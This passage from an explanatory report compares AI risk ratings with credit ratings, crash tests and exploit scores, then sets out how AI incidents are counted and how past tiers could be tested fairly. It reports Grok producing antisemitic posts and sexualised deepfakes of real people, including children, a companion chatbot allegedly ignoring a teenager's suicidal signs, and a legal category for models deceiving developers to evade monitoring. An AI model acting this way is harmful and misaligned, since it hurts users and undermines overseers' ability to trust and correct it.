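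Mandel defends the agencies by pointing out that, in both columns, a better grade in 2006 meant fewer defaults by 2016. He argues that nobody can foresee how deep a recession will be, so one can reasonably expect agencies to assess only relative risk within a sector.

The order does rescue something. An investor who had to choose between two mortgage bonds in 2006 did well to take the one with the better grade, since bonds below investment grade were nearly four times as likely to default as prime ones. But investors also had to choose between mortgage bonds and other debt, and here the order was little help. It fails even between the two columns of the table, because 46% of high-grade mortgage bonds defaulted compared with only 44% of CDOs below investment grade. (Not all CDOs held mortgages, which probably explains some of this.)

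Nor does the order help a bank or pension fund that bought AAA bonds because it needed safety. The agencies had encouraged this use. As Mandel himself notes, S&P describes an AAA bond as one that can withstand a downturn like the Great Depression. That is a claim about absolute risk, and the defaults after 2006 count heavily against it, although house prices did fall unusually far. (How much the holders lost is a different matter, since a default on a top tranche can still leave them with most of their money.)

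Mandel would judge agencies by whether they follow their published methods, rather than by how their ratings turn out. This is an audit in the sense used earlier. It would have missed the problem, because an agency could have followed its method perfectly and still badly underestimated how many homeowners would default together.

### Cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that car insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its side test, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Engineers measure the forces on two dummies and how far the car's structure bends inwards.

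*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by Teoh and Lund, is the most convincing check of these ratings. They compared 72 groups of car models that all had head and torso side airbags as standard, to show what the rating adds beyond the presence of an airbag. The data on deaths came from a government census of fatal crashes on American public roads from 2000 to 2009.

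Teoh and Lund divided the deaths by two measures of exposure. The first was the total number of years that cars of each kind were registered. This number is accurate, but technology that prevents crashes will reduce a car's deaths per year even if the car protects its driver badly. The second was the number of drivers in left-side crashes that the police recorded. This isolates the protection a car gives once it is hit, but the number is an estimate from a sample of about 50,000 crashes a year.

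They then adjusted the risk per crash for the driver's age and sex and for the car's type and weight, because a heavier car protects its driver better in many crashes regardless of its design. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of death change with the rating while the other factors stay the same.

| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Deaths per million registered car-years | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Adjusted risk compared with poor |
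| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 150 | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 17.11 | 347 | |

Both measures of exposure give the same order and nearly the same differences, and the adjustment changed little. The table uses a rating that Teoh and Lund recalculated without the dummy in the back seat, because they were studying drivers. With the rating that car buyers saw, marginal cars had slightly fewer deaths per crash than acceptable ones (126 and 135 per 100,000), though good cars were far safer than poor ones. Among the parts of the rating, the score for the car's structure had the strongest relationship with deaths, while the score for the driver's head and neck did not predict them.

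IIHS was checking its own ratings, and because the side test began only in 2003, some of the deaths probably happened before the institute had tested the car. This matters much less for a crash test than it would for an AI tier that rests on judgement, because knowing about past deaths could easily change an expert's opinion but cannot change how far a barrier pushes in a door.

Applying the previous section's method to the drivers in the table gives a Gini ratio of only about 0.23, compared with 0.83 for S&P's company ratings over one year. This is mainly because a driver's survival depends heavily on things the rating leaves out, such as crash speed and the other vehicle's size. Good cars also carried 61% of the drivers in crashes, so they accounted for 42% of the deaths despite their low risk. A rating can therefore have a low Gini ratio even when it separates products whose risks differ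 nearly fourfold. The harm a chatbot does probably depends just as heavily on who is using it, so an evaluator should publish the rate of harm in each tier as well as the Gini ratio.

Ratings from other crash tests have been more weakly linked to driver deaths. In 2012 IIHS added a frontal test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, because by then nearly all cars were rated good in the older frontal test. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of cars rated good in the new test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, which was not statistically significant.

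Part of the explanation is that police data do not identify crashes of the kind the test imitates, so the study had to include all frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), an earlier study attributed about a quarter of serious and fatal frontal crashes to this kind. If the rating made a difference only in that quarter, a 12% overall reduction would mean that crashes of this kind fell by nearly half. This is a rough guess, but it shows how a rating can look much less valuable than it is when the outcome data include events it was not designed to cover.

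Carmakers have also changed their cars in response to the tests. About 10% of the cars in the new frontal test earned a good rating at the start, and virtually all do now. This is excellent for drivers, but a rating that every product receives no longer distinguishes one from another. AI developers also train their models to do better on published tests, which may make ratings less useful in the same way. Whether the products become safer depends on how closely the test resembles actual use.

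Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, rates cars with stars. Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared cars that had collided with other cars, which makes it easier to allow for the speed of the crash. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none for severe and fatal injuries, but there was no significant difference for minor injuries. Lie and Tingvall also warn that the relationship may be weaker for individual car models than for the groups.

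*Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no relationship between a car's rating and rear-passenger deaths in crashes where the impact was on the passenger's own side. In these crashes, 57.9% of rear passengers died in cars rated good and 55.0% in cars rated poor. Only 172 of the passengers were in rated cars, so chance could hide a sizeable difference. A more serious problem is that the study covered only fatal crashes. If a good car saves everyone inside and nobody in the other vehicle dies, the crash is left out of the sample, which makes safe cars look more like dangerous ones than they should. A researcher who compared AI products using only a list of harmful incidents would make the same mistake.

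### Software flaws

Companies that run software learn of far more security flaws than they can fix at once. Many decide what to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that would allow. It does not measure how likely an attack is, although people often treat a high score as a warning of one.

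The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that also maintains CVSS, publishes an estimate for each known flaw. The inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions, any published exploit code, and its CVSS ratings, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). A machine-learning model is trained to identify which combinations of these inputs were associated with exploitation in the past. The first version used 16 inputs and the third used 1,477, according to *SecScore* (2024).

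Analysts judge such scores by two measures, which *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines. Suppose a company repairs every flaw above a certain score. Efficiency is the share of the repaired flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of the exploited flaws that the company repaired. A company that repairs everything has perfect coverage and terrible efficiency. To balance the two, one can choose the cut-off with the highest F1 score:

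F1 = 2 × efficiency × coverage ÷ (efficiency + coverage)

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version, checked each system's scores for 1 December 2022 against the same record of exploitation. The table shows each system's results at its best F1 score.

| System | Repair flaws scoring at least | Efficiency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS version 3 | 9.7 out of 10 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
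| EPSS version 1 | 0.20 | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | 0.16 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 | 0.36 | 78.5% | 67.8% |

A company that followed CVSS would have repaired 13.7% of all flaws, including 32.3% of those that attackers exploited. This was better than picking flaws at random, but not by much, and more than nine in ten repairs would have been for flaws that attackers did not exploit. The first version of EPSS found almost the same share of exploited flaws by flagging 2.9% of all flaws.

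The first EPSS paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), reported a similar gap. Repairing every flaw with the maximum CVSS score took 432 repairs and covered 14.9% of the exploited flaws. Choosing flaws by EPSS score gave the same coverage with 61 repairs.

CVSS may still be a good measure of severity, because a flaw could be devastating and still not interest any attacker. EPSS, in turn, doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that security teams often combine the two. The results count against treating severity as a forecast of attacks, and a similar mistake is easy to make with OpenAI's capability levels and AILuminate's grades.

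EPSS also has weaknesses as a forecast. An attack that nobody detects counts as no attack, so the model may learn to predict which flaws people watch closely. EPSS's developers also carried out the 2022 comparison themselves. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model's code. But anyone can download the scores for any past day, which matters more for validation than access to the code, because outsiders can compare old scores with later attacks without knowing how the model works. They could also test calibration, which efficiency and coverage don't measure, by checking whether attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws with a score of 0.10.

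The 30-day forecasts are quick to check but awkward for longer-term planning. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* extends them to a year by assuming that the score stays constant, which it describes as naive. A flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation in 30 days then has a chance of 1 − 0.99^(365/30), or about 11.5%, in a year. The same formula gives the cumulative default rate for bonds when the default rate is the same in every period. The estimate will be badly wrong for a flaw whose score jumps when someone publishes code for exploiting it.

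### Which of these advantages AI models have

Crash tests, EPSS and the mortgage grades all have a clearly defined outcome. A clear outcome is necessary, but the mortgage grades show that it is not enough. AI evaluators could define outcomes this clearly, but the wording of their tiers shows that they mostly haven't.

The number of past events is hard to judge because many of them can share a cause. Teoh and Lund studied 357 deaths, nearly all from separate crashes. The rating agencies had data on millions of home loans, but the losses that mattered depended on a single event, a national fall in house prices, and their data contained hardly any examples of one. AI models produce a huge number of minor failures, such as wrong answers and bad advice, but far fewer known cases of severe harm. Because many products share an underlying model, a thousand incidents from one faulty update may provide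 little more evidence than a single incident.

Exposure is known for cars and easy to count for software flaws, since each flaw is one item over the forecast's 30-day window. Developers of AI models can count conversations and users, but outside evaluators seldom have those counts broken down by product, age group and topic, as a test of Common Sense Media's tiers would require.

AI models are weakest on stability, because a company can change its chatbot overnight without renaming it. A 2008 Ford Taurus keeps the same structure for as long as it is on the road, so a single crash test stays relevant for many years. Mortgages changed as lenders offered riskier and riskier loans, while the agencies relied on the history of earlier ones. Attackers also change their methods quickly, so EPSS updates every score daily and predicts only a month ahead. An AI evaluator could similarly publish dated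 ratings of particular versions and forecast only weeks or months ahead.

Such short forecasts would have to concern common failures, since severe ones are too rare to count in a month. But a rating that predicts one level of harm may not predict another. Euro NCAP's stars, for example, separated safer cars from more dangerous ones for severe and fatal injuries but not for minor ones. An evaluator who showed that a tier predicts bad advice would still have to show that it predicts injuries.

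## What counts as a failure for an AI model, and what the incident records contain

Anyone checking AI risk tiers against later harm must decide what a failure is before counting any. Bond defaults are easier to identify because a missed payment happens on a particular day, creditors notice it, and it is a default whatever caused it. Harm from an AI system may build up over months of private conversation, and it counts against the system only if the system helped to cause it. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the definitions in use can give very different counts.

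### The choices behind a count

Some definitions of an AI incident cover almost every kind of harm. The one in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. This breadth is reasonable for a general record, but someone testing a tier should count only the harms that the tier was meant to cover. If Common Sense Media rates a chatbot on teenagers' mental health, the count should include suicide attempts but not plagiarised essays.

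Severity needs a cut-off too. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms from AI. Its editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which allows events as mild as an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone later corrected. Without a cut-off or severity weights, a product with ten corrected filings would look worse than a product with one death.

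Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. This definition suits a test of residual risk, because a safeguard that worked should not count against the product.

Misuse is harder to classify. In February 2024, a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues (Williams and Scurrell, 2026, *The Watchtower Imperative*). The software that made the deepfakes may have worked as its developer intended. The case should count against a tier that claims to measure how well a product resists criminal use, but not against one that concerns accidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of recorded incidents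 that someone caused on purpose has been growing, so how misuse is counted increasingly affects the total.

The rater must also decide when a system has caused a harm. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only cause or the main one. This question is easy to answer when a driverless car hits a parked van. It is much harder in another case that Williams and Scurrell cite, the suicide of a fourteen-year-old whose AI companion had allegedly fostered dependency and ignored signs of suicidal thinking. Nobody can observe what the child would have done without the chatbot, so careful reviewers could disagree.

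The rater has to decide whether to count failures against a model, a product or a company, and whether to count each version separately. Atherton and McGregor's form has fields for editors to enter the developer, the organisation or person that used the system, and the name of the product or model, but no separate field for the version.

### One incident under different rules

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, produced antisemitic posts and praised Adolf Hitler when users prompted it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts that this happened shortly after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters. Screenshots spread within hours. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text responses.

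| Rule | Number of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Count only death, injury and financial loss | Probably 0 |
| Also count harm to communities, with the whole episode as one event | 1 |
| Count every harmful post | As many as there were posts |
| Leave out posts that users deliberately provoked | Possibly 0 |
| Count only failures of the version from before the update | 0 |
| Count all failures of the company's products | 1, plus any from other xAI products |

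Each of these rules is defensible for some purpose. An evaluator who tested Grok in June and rated only that version made no claim about the filters xAI chose in July. But a parent who read the rating wanted to know about the product called Grok, and a company's willingness to relax its filters is part of the risk of using its products. If the update changed only the filters, not the underlying model, an evaluator who rates models without their filters could also fairly count no incidents, while an evaluator who rates products should count one.

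As with credit defaults, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Otherwise, evaluators could defend whatever tier they had given Grok, by pointing to the version change if the tier was good or counting every post if it was bad.

### How events enter the records

Anyone can submit a news article, court document or other source to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. An editor checks that the source describes a specific event that an AI system helped to cause and that harmed or nearly harmed someone. The editor then writes a short summary, or adds the source to the existing record if the event already has one. A later lawsuit or fine also goes into the original record. The database collects allegations, and its editors don't investigate whether they are true.

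Two of these rules matter particularly for a test of risk tiers. First, editors may file a repeated failure as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, causes and harms are much the same. The number of incidents can therefore be far smaller than the number of harmful events, and a product that fails the same way a thousand times may look much like one that failed once. Second, editors must not guess who made a system. If a fraud victim heard a cloned voice and nobody knows which software produced it, the incident stays in the database but cannot count against any rated product.

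Dates can also be uncertain. Editors use the date of the event if they can find it, otherwise the date when the harm began, and may fall back on the date of a lawsuit or even an article. A harm that occurred in 2024 but became public through a lawsuit in 2026 could therefore end up in the wrong cohort.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on the events that involve AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The models then classify each article, and if the articles' classifications differ from the event's, the monitor uses the majority classification. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and assign the type and severity of harm.

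The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit a year after an injury could enter the record as a second incident. The OECD does not verify the news stories, and an event that no news outlet covers can't enter the record. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission process.

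These differences greatly affect the totals. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, nearly eleven times as many. An evaluator could find many failures or very few for the same products, depending on which record it used.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents at about 1,600. According to the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, each type of harm gets its own severity rating, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which helps anyone who wants to count only severe incidents. But the tracker adds no new events, and its classifier can't supply details missing from the original reports, such as version numbers.

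### How well machines classify the reports

In June 2026 MIT published a pilot study of how well language models classify AI incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents, at least one from each of seven areas of risk. They independently rated each incident on five classification schemes, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Eight language models received the same instructions, and MIT compared their answers with the consensus.

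The human reviewers did not agree very well. Their weighted kappa, the measure of agreement described earlier, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. The severity figure comes from 100 pairs of ratings, because the reviewers rated each incident for ten types of harm. MIT suggests that incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience contributed to the disagreement.

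Several models matched or exceeded this human baseline on severity, area of risk and cause with their original instructions. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models initially agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every scheme. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same classification 94% of the time when given the same incident again, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

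These results are encouraging for an inexpensive way of sorting incidents, but they are weak evidence that the severity ratings are accurate. With only ten incidents, changing one answer moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points on schemes that give each incident one rating. MIT also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

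The human baseline was also easy to beat, because MIT compared the people with each other but the models with the consensus. Suppose one reviewer rates the severity of an injury as 2, the other rates it as 4, and they settle on 3. A model that answers 3 agrees perfectly with the consensus, although it is one level away from each reviewer's own rating.

The low agreement between the human reviewers is the bigger concern for a test of risk tiers. If a failure is defined as "an incident of severity 4 or worse", two competent reviewers could produce noticeably different lists of failures from the same reports. An evaluator would need several reviewers and much clearer definitions of the severity levels.

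### Why the yearly counts are not rates

According to Stanford HAI's annual reports, the AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so these totals may not match the database today.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people used AI, how often each use caused harm, and how much of the harm got into the database, so a rise in the count doesn't by itself show that AI became more dangerous. For illustration, if use had doubled each year and reporting had stayed the same, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 39% over the two years. If reporting had instead increased because journalists became more interested in AI, the true fall would have been larger.

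The mix of incidents has changed too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share involving fraud and manipulation has risen since 2021. A rise in the total could come entirely from deepfake scams, in which case it would not be evidence about the chatbots that Common Sense Media rates. Simon Mylius, who helped build the MIT tracker, told TIME that the database's lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns".

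Williams and Scurrell consider the yearly totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious ones. They are surely right, but this doesn't show whether incidents are becoming more common, since the share that gets recorded may have gone up or down. Underreporting alone wouldn't ruin a comparison between tiers. If the database recorded one incident in a hundred for every product, the riskier tier would still have more recorded incidents per user. The comparison fails when the recorded share differs between products, and there are good reasons to expect that it does.

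Popular products attract more reporters, so the same harm is more likely to make the news if it involves ChatGPT than an obscure companion app. Stanford HAI describes the database's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. A chatbot used mainly in Indonesia could therefore look safer than it is. Atherton and McGregor add that harms inside private organisations and to marginalised groups are probably underrepresented. Press attention also changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a study based on the OECD's monitor, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some rise, some decline and some come and go as a proportion of the total.

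Incident records are most likely to miss diffuse harms. Suppose a hiring tool rejects slightly more qualified women than men. The total harm may be large, but no single applicant can know that the tool is why they didn't get a job. Atherton and McGregor classify a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue" rather than an incident. Such records will make products with spectacular failures look worse than products that do a little harm to many people.

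A company that discloses its own failures looks worse in the incident records. Suppose two developers each cause 20 incidents. One publishes all of them, and journalists discover five of the other's. The developer that published then appears four times as dangerous. This is a serious problem for the AI Safety Index in particular, because the Future of Life Institute's panel gives credit for openness. Companies that earn better grades by being open may have more recorded incidents for the same reason, and a simple comparison of grades with incident counts would then make the better-graded companies look more dangerous.

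The rating can bias the record in the opposite direction. If an evaluator publicly rates a chatbot unacceptable, journalists and lawyers may look harder for people it harmed, which would make the rating seem more accurate than it was.

### The missing measure of exposure

The editors of the AI Incident Database point out that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Airlines know how far they carry people, but outsiders seldom know how much people use an AI product. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the lack of a standard way to track real-world use and its consequences is a basic obstacle to regulating AI. Developers can withhold such information as a trade secret.

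In the meantime, an evaluator could use substitutes. Companies sometimes announce how many people use a product each week, but they choose when to announce it and how to define a user. Counts of app downloads and website visits come from outside the company, but they leave out people who use a model through other software. The simplest substitute is time on the market, measured for example in product-months, but it gives a chatbot with a million users the same weight as one with a thousand.

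Surveys can measure use by a particular group. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey by Common Sense Media in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. Multiplying that share by the size of the age group gives a rough number of teenagers exposed, but not how many conversations they had or with which product.

The choice of substitute can reverse a ranking. Suppose a general chatbot has 300 million users and 30 recorded incidents, while a companion app has 10 million users and 3 incidents. The chatbot has 0.1 incidents per million users and the app has 0.3, so the app looks three times as dangerous. But if each of the app's users spends five times as long in conversation as each of the chatbot's, the app has the lower rate per hour. An evaluator who doesn't know the hours can at least state that the ranking would flip if the app's users spent more than three times as long.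 Teoh and Lund's two measures of exposure for crash tests served the same purpose.

A survey can sometimes replace the incident record, because the number of respondents gives the denominator for a rate. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in their own organisations. The share reporting any incidents stayed at 8% in 2024 and 2025, while the count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. Among organisations with incidents, though, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey leaves out China and depends on what leaders know and will admit, but its incident rate doesn't rely on news coverage. An evaluator could survey users of rated products, asking which product they used, how much, and what went wrong.

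### What developers must report by law

Mandatory reports could remove some of these biases, since a company would have to report a failure whether or not a journalist had found it. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since settled the final form of its own law. This is how the European and American duties stood in early December 2026:

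| Law | In force | Deadline | Do reports become public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duty on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Not normally; the Act's confidentiality rules apply |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
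| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No reports exist yet |

The European threshold is the lowest. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* notes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines these as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single suicide to which a chatbot contributed could therefore qualify. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten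 for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, Wei and Heim described it as awaiting implementation. That same month, the European Commission proposed postponing much of the rules for high-risk systems.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It concerns catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly summarises as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller events can also count as incidents, such as when a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, or when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Some of the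 law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the duty to report incidents covers any developer of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot would usually fall outside these categories. The Grok episode would also have fallen outside them if it had happened a year later, although in Europe it might have counted as a breach of fundamental-rights law.

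Researchers will see little of what California collects. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions sent to the legislature and governor may have parts removed. ObjectSecurity describes the yearly summaries as anonymised and aggregated, so no one will be able to use them to match incidents to rated products.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Each incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE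 Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California requires the same four items. Neither state requires the model's version or the number of people using it, so an evaluator who obtained every report might still be unable to calculate a rate of harm for even one tier.

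## How to design a fair test of past tiers

In a fair test, researchers set the rules before looking at the incidents and apply them to every rated product, including those that make the evaluator look bad. Two problems still remain. Some ratings already account for the harm that researchers would use to test them, and a bad rating may lead a company to prevent the predicted harm.

### The procedure

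Suppose an evaluator has placed 20 chatbots in a Low tier and 20 in a High tier, and a researcher wants to know whether the High group later did more harm.

The researcher first freezes the tiers by listing every rated chatbot with its version, its tier, the date the tier became public and the date of the latest evidence behind it. For old ratings, archived copies of the evaluator's web pages can establish the dates. For new ones, the evaluator can publish the list. If it wants to keep the tiers private for a while, it can instead publish a short code computed from the list, which would no longer match if anyone altered the list. The next section describes OpenAI's frozen forecasts about its own models.

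The researcher next defines harm and sets the follow-up period. The definition might cover suicide attempts and deaths to which a chatbot contributed in the 12 months after the tiers became public. Because reports arrive late, the plan also needs a closing date for them. For example, the study could count incidents that happened in 2027 and came to light by the end of 2028. Without a closing date, older cohorts will look worse because journalists and lawyers have had longer to find their incidents. If the evaluator publishes several grades for each product, the plan has to specify which one is being tested.

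All 40 chatbots then form the cohort, even if the evaluator later changes a tier or a company withdraws its product. If a chatbot is withdrawn in March, the test counts its use up to March and still includes its incidents.

Exposure data is the hardest part to obtain. One possible route is to give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. Such assessments are meant to examine risks inside the company, but the same access could let an evaluator count conversations by version, topic and age group.

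The people who judge the incidents shouldn't know the tiers, because a reviewer who knows that a chatbot is in the High tier may be quicker to blame it. Someone first removes the product's name and tier from each report. Two reviewers then decide independently whether the report meets the definition, and a third settles disagreements. A reviewer may still recognise Grok from its style or from the news, so the researcher can ask reviewers to guess each tier and check whether they do better than chance.

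The test should also compare the tiers with other ways of predicting incidents. One baseline is popularity, since heavily used chatbots will have more incidents anyway. Another is capability, because an evaluator might be giving worse tiers to more capable models without having learned anything else about them. Last year's incident rate is probably the hardest baseline to beat, since a product that often caused harm last year may well do so again. If the tiers predict incidents no better than that rate does, a parent could use a list of past incidents instead.

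Here is an invented result in which 8 of the 40 chatbots cause at least one incident:

| Chatbots | Low tier | High tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More popular half | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Less popular half | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The tiers have a Gini ratio of 0.31. Treating the more popular half of the chatbots as the riskier group gives 0.47, so popularity is the better predictor. But High-tier chatbots did worse among both popular and unpopular chatbots, which suggests that the tiers add some information beyond popularity. Comparing only the Gini ratios would miss this. With good exposure data, the researcher could instead compare incidents per conversation, which would remove most of popularity's advantage.

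Finally, the researcher publishes the result whatever it is. To show how well the tiers discriminate, the report should give the Gini ratio with its margin of error, along with each tier's number of products, amount of use and number of incidents. Since existing tiers have no stated incident rates, the researcher can test calibration by using each tier's rate in the first cohort as the forecast for the second.

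### Ratings that already include the harm

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Grok, dated 22 January 2026, rates the chatbot Unacceptable. Grok was already at the centre of a scandal by then, because people had been using its account on X since the summer of 2025 to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. This became a trend in December, and by early January users were requesting nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The next day xAI restricted the account's ability to edit images of real people, but Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing deepfakes fairly easily.

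The assessment lists these images among its main findings, cites the investigations, and says that the testers used press reports to understand the scale of the problem. The rating therefore came after the scandal was public and can't count as a forecast of it.

Common Sense Media (2026) announced on 27 January that Grok was not safe for teens. The rating can't serve as evidence of foresight about the scandal, because the scandal helped to produce it. This is not a fault in the rating, since parents would have been worse informed if Common Sense Media had ignored the scandal.

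A researcher could still test the rating on harm that occurred after it became public, but would need to date each case by when the harm occurred. In March 2026 three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had used their photos to produce child sexual abuse material. If the images were made before the rating, the case belongs to the earlier scandal, even if an incident record dates it by the lawsuit. Common Sense Media began its tests in November 2025, before the trend surged in December and January. If it had frozen a provisional tier that November, a researcher could have tested that tier on the surge.

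The AI Safety Index has a similar problem. Its December 2025 edition placed xAI fourth, and its July 2026 edition placed it seventh.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence collected up to | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| xAI's place | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| xAI's overall score | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| xAI's grade for current harms | F | F |
| Separate indicator for major incidents | No | Yes |

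Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and for military use. The evidence on safety incidents that it gave its panel included the Grok images, and reviewers criticised xAI for them. The January scandal over those images is not a fair test of the July grade, because it is one of the reasons for that grade.

The new indicator probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, and its grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing also dropped. It returned the institute's survey for the December edition but not for the July one.

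The December edition can be tested on the scandal because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the scandal peaked. xAI's overall score was higher than those of four of the other seven companies, which looks like a miss. But the edition also gave xAI the only F for current harms, so a researcher who chose between these grades after January could defend calling it a miss or a success. One scandal would be weak evidence whichever grade the researcher used.

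Researchers can test the July grades against events after publication. Because those grades now reflect past incidents, comparing them with last year's incident rate is especially important, as that rate might explain any success they have.

### How many models a test needs

Even very informative tiers can fail a small test. Suppose each chatbot in the Low tier has a 10% chance of causing at least one incident in a year, and each in the High tier has a 30% chance. With 20 chatbots per tier, we would expect 2 chatbots in Low and 6 in High to cause incidents.

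Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the tiers made no difference. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose which 8 of the 40 chatbots have incidents. In 9,040,770 of these, or 11.8%, no more than two of the eight are in the Low tier. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.24. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which would require at least nine affected chatbots in the High tier if two in the Low tier were affected.

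If researchers repeated this study many times, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, known as 80% power, they need roughly this many chatbots in each tier:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

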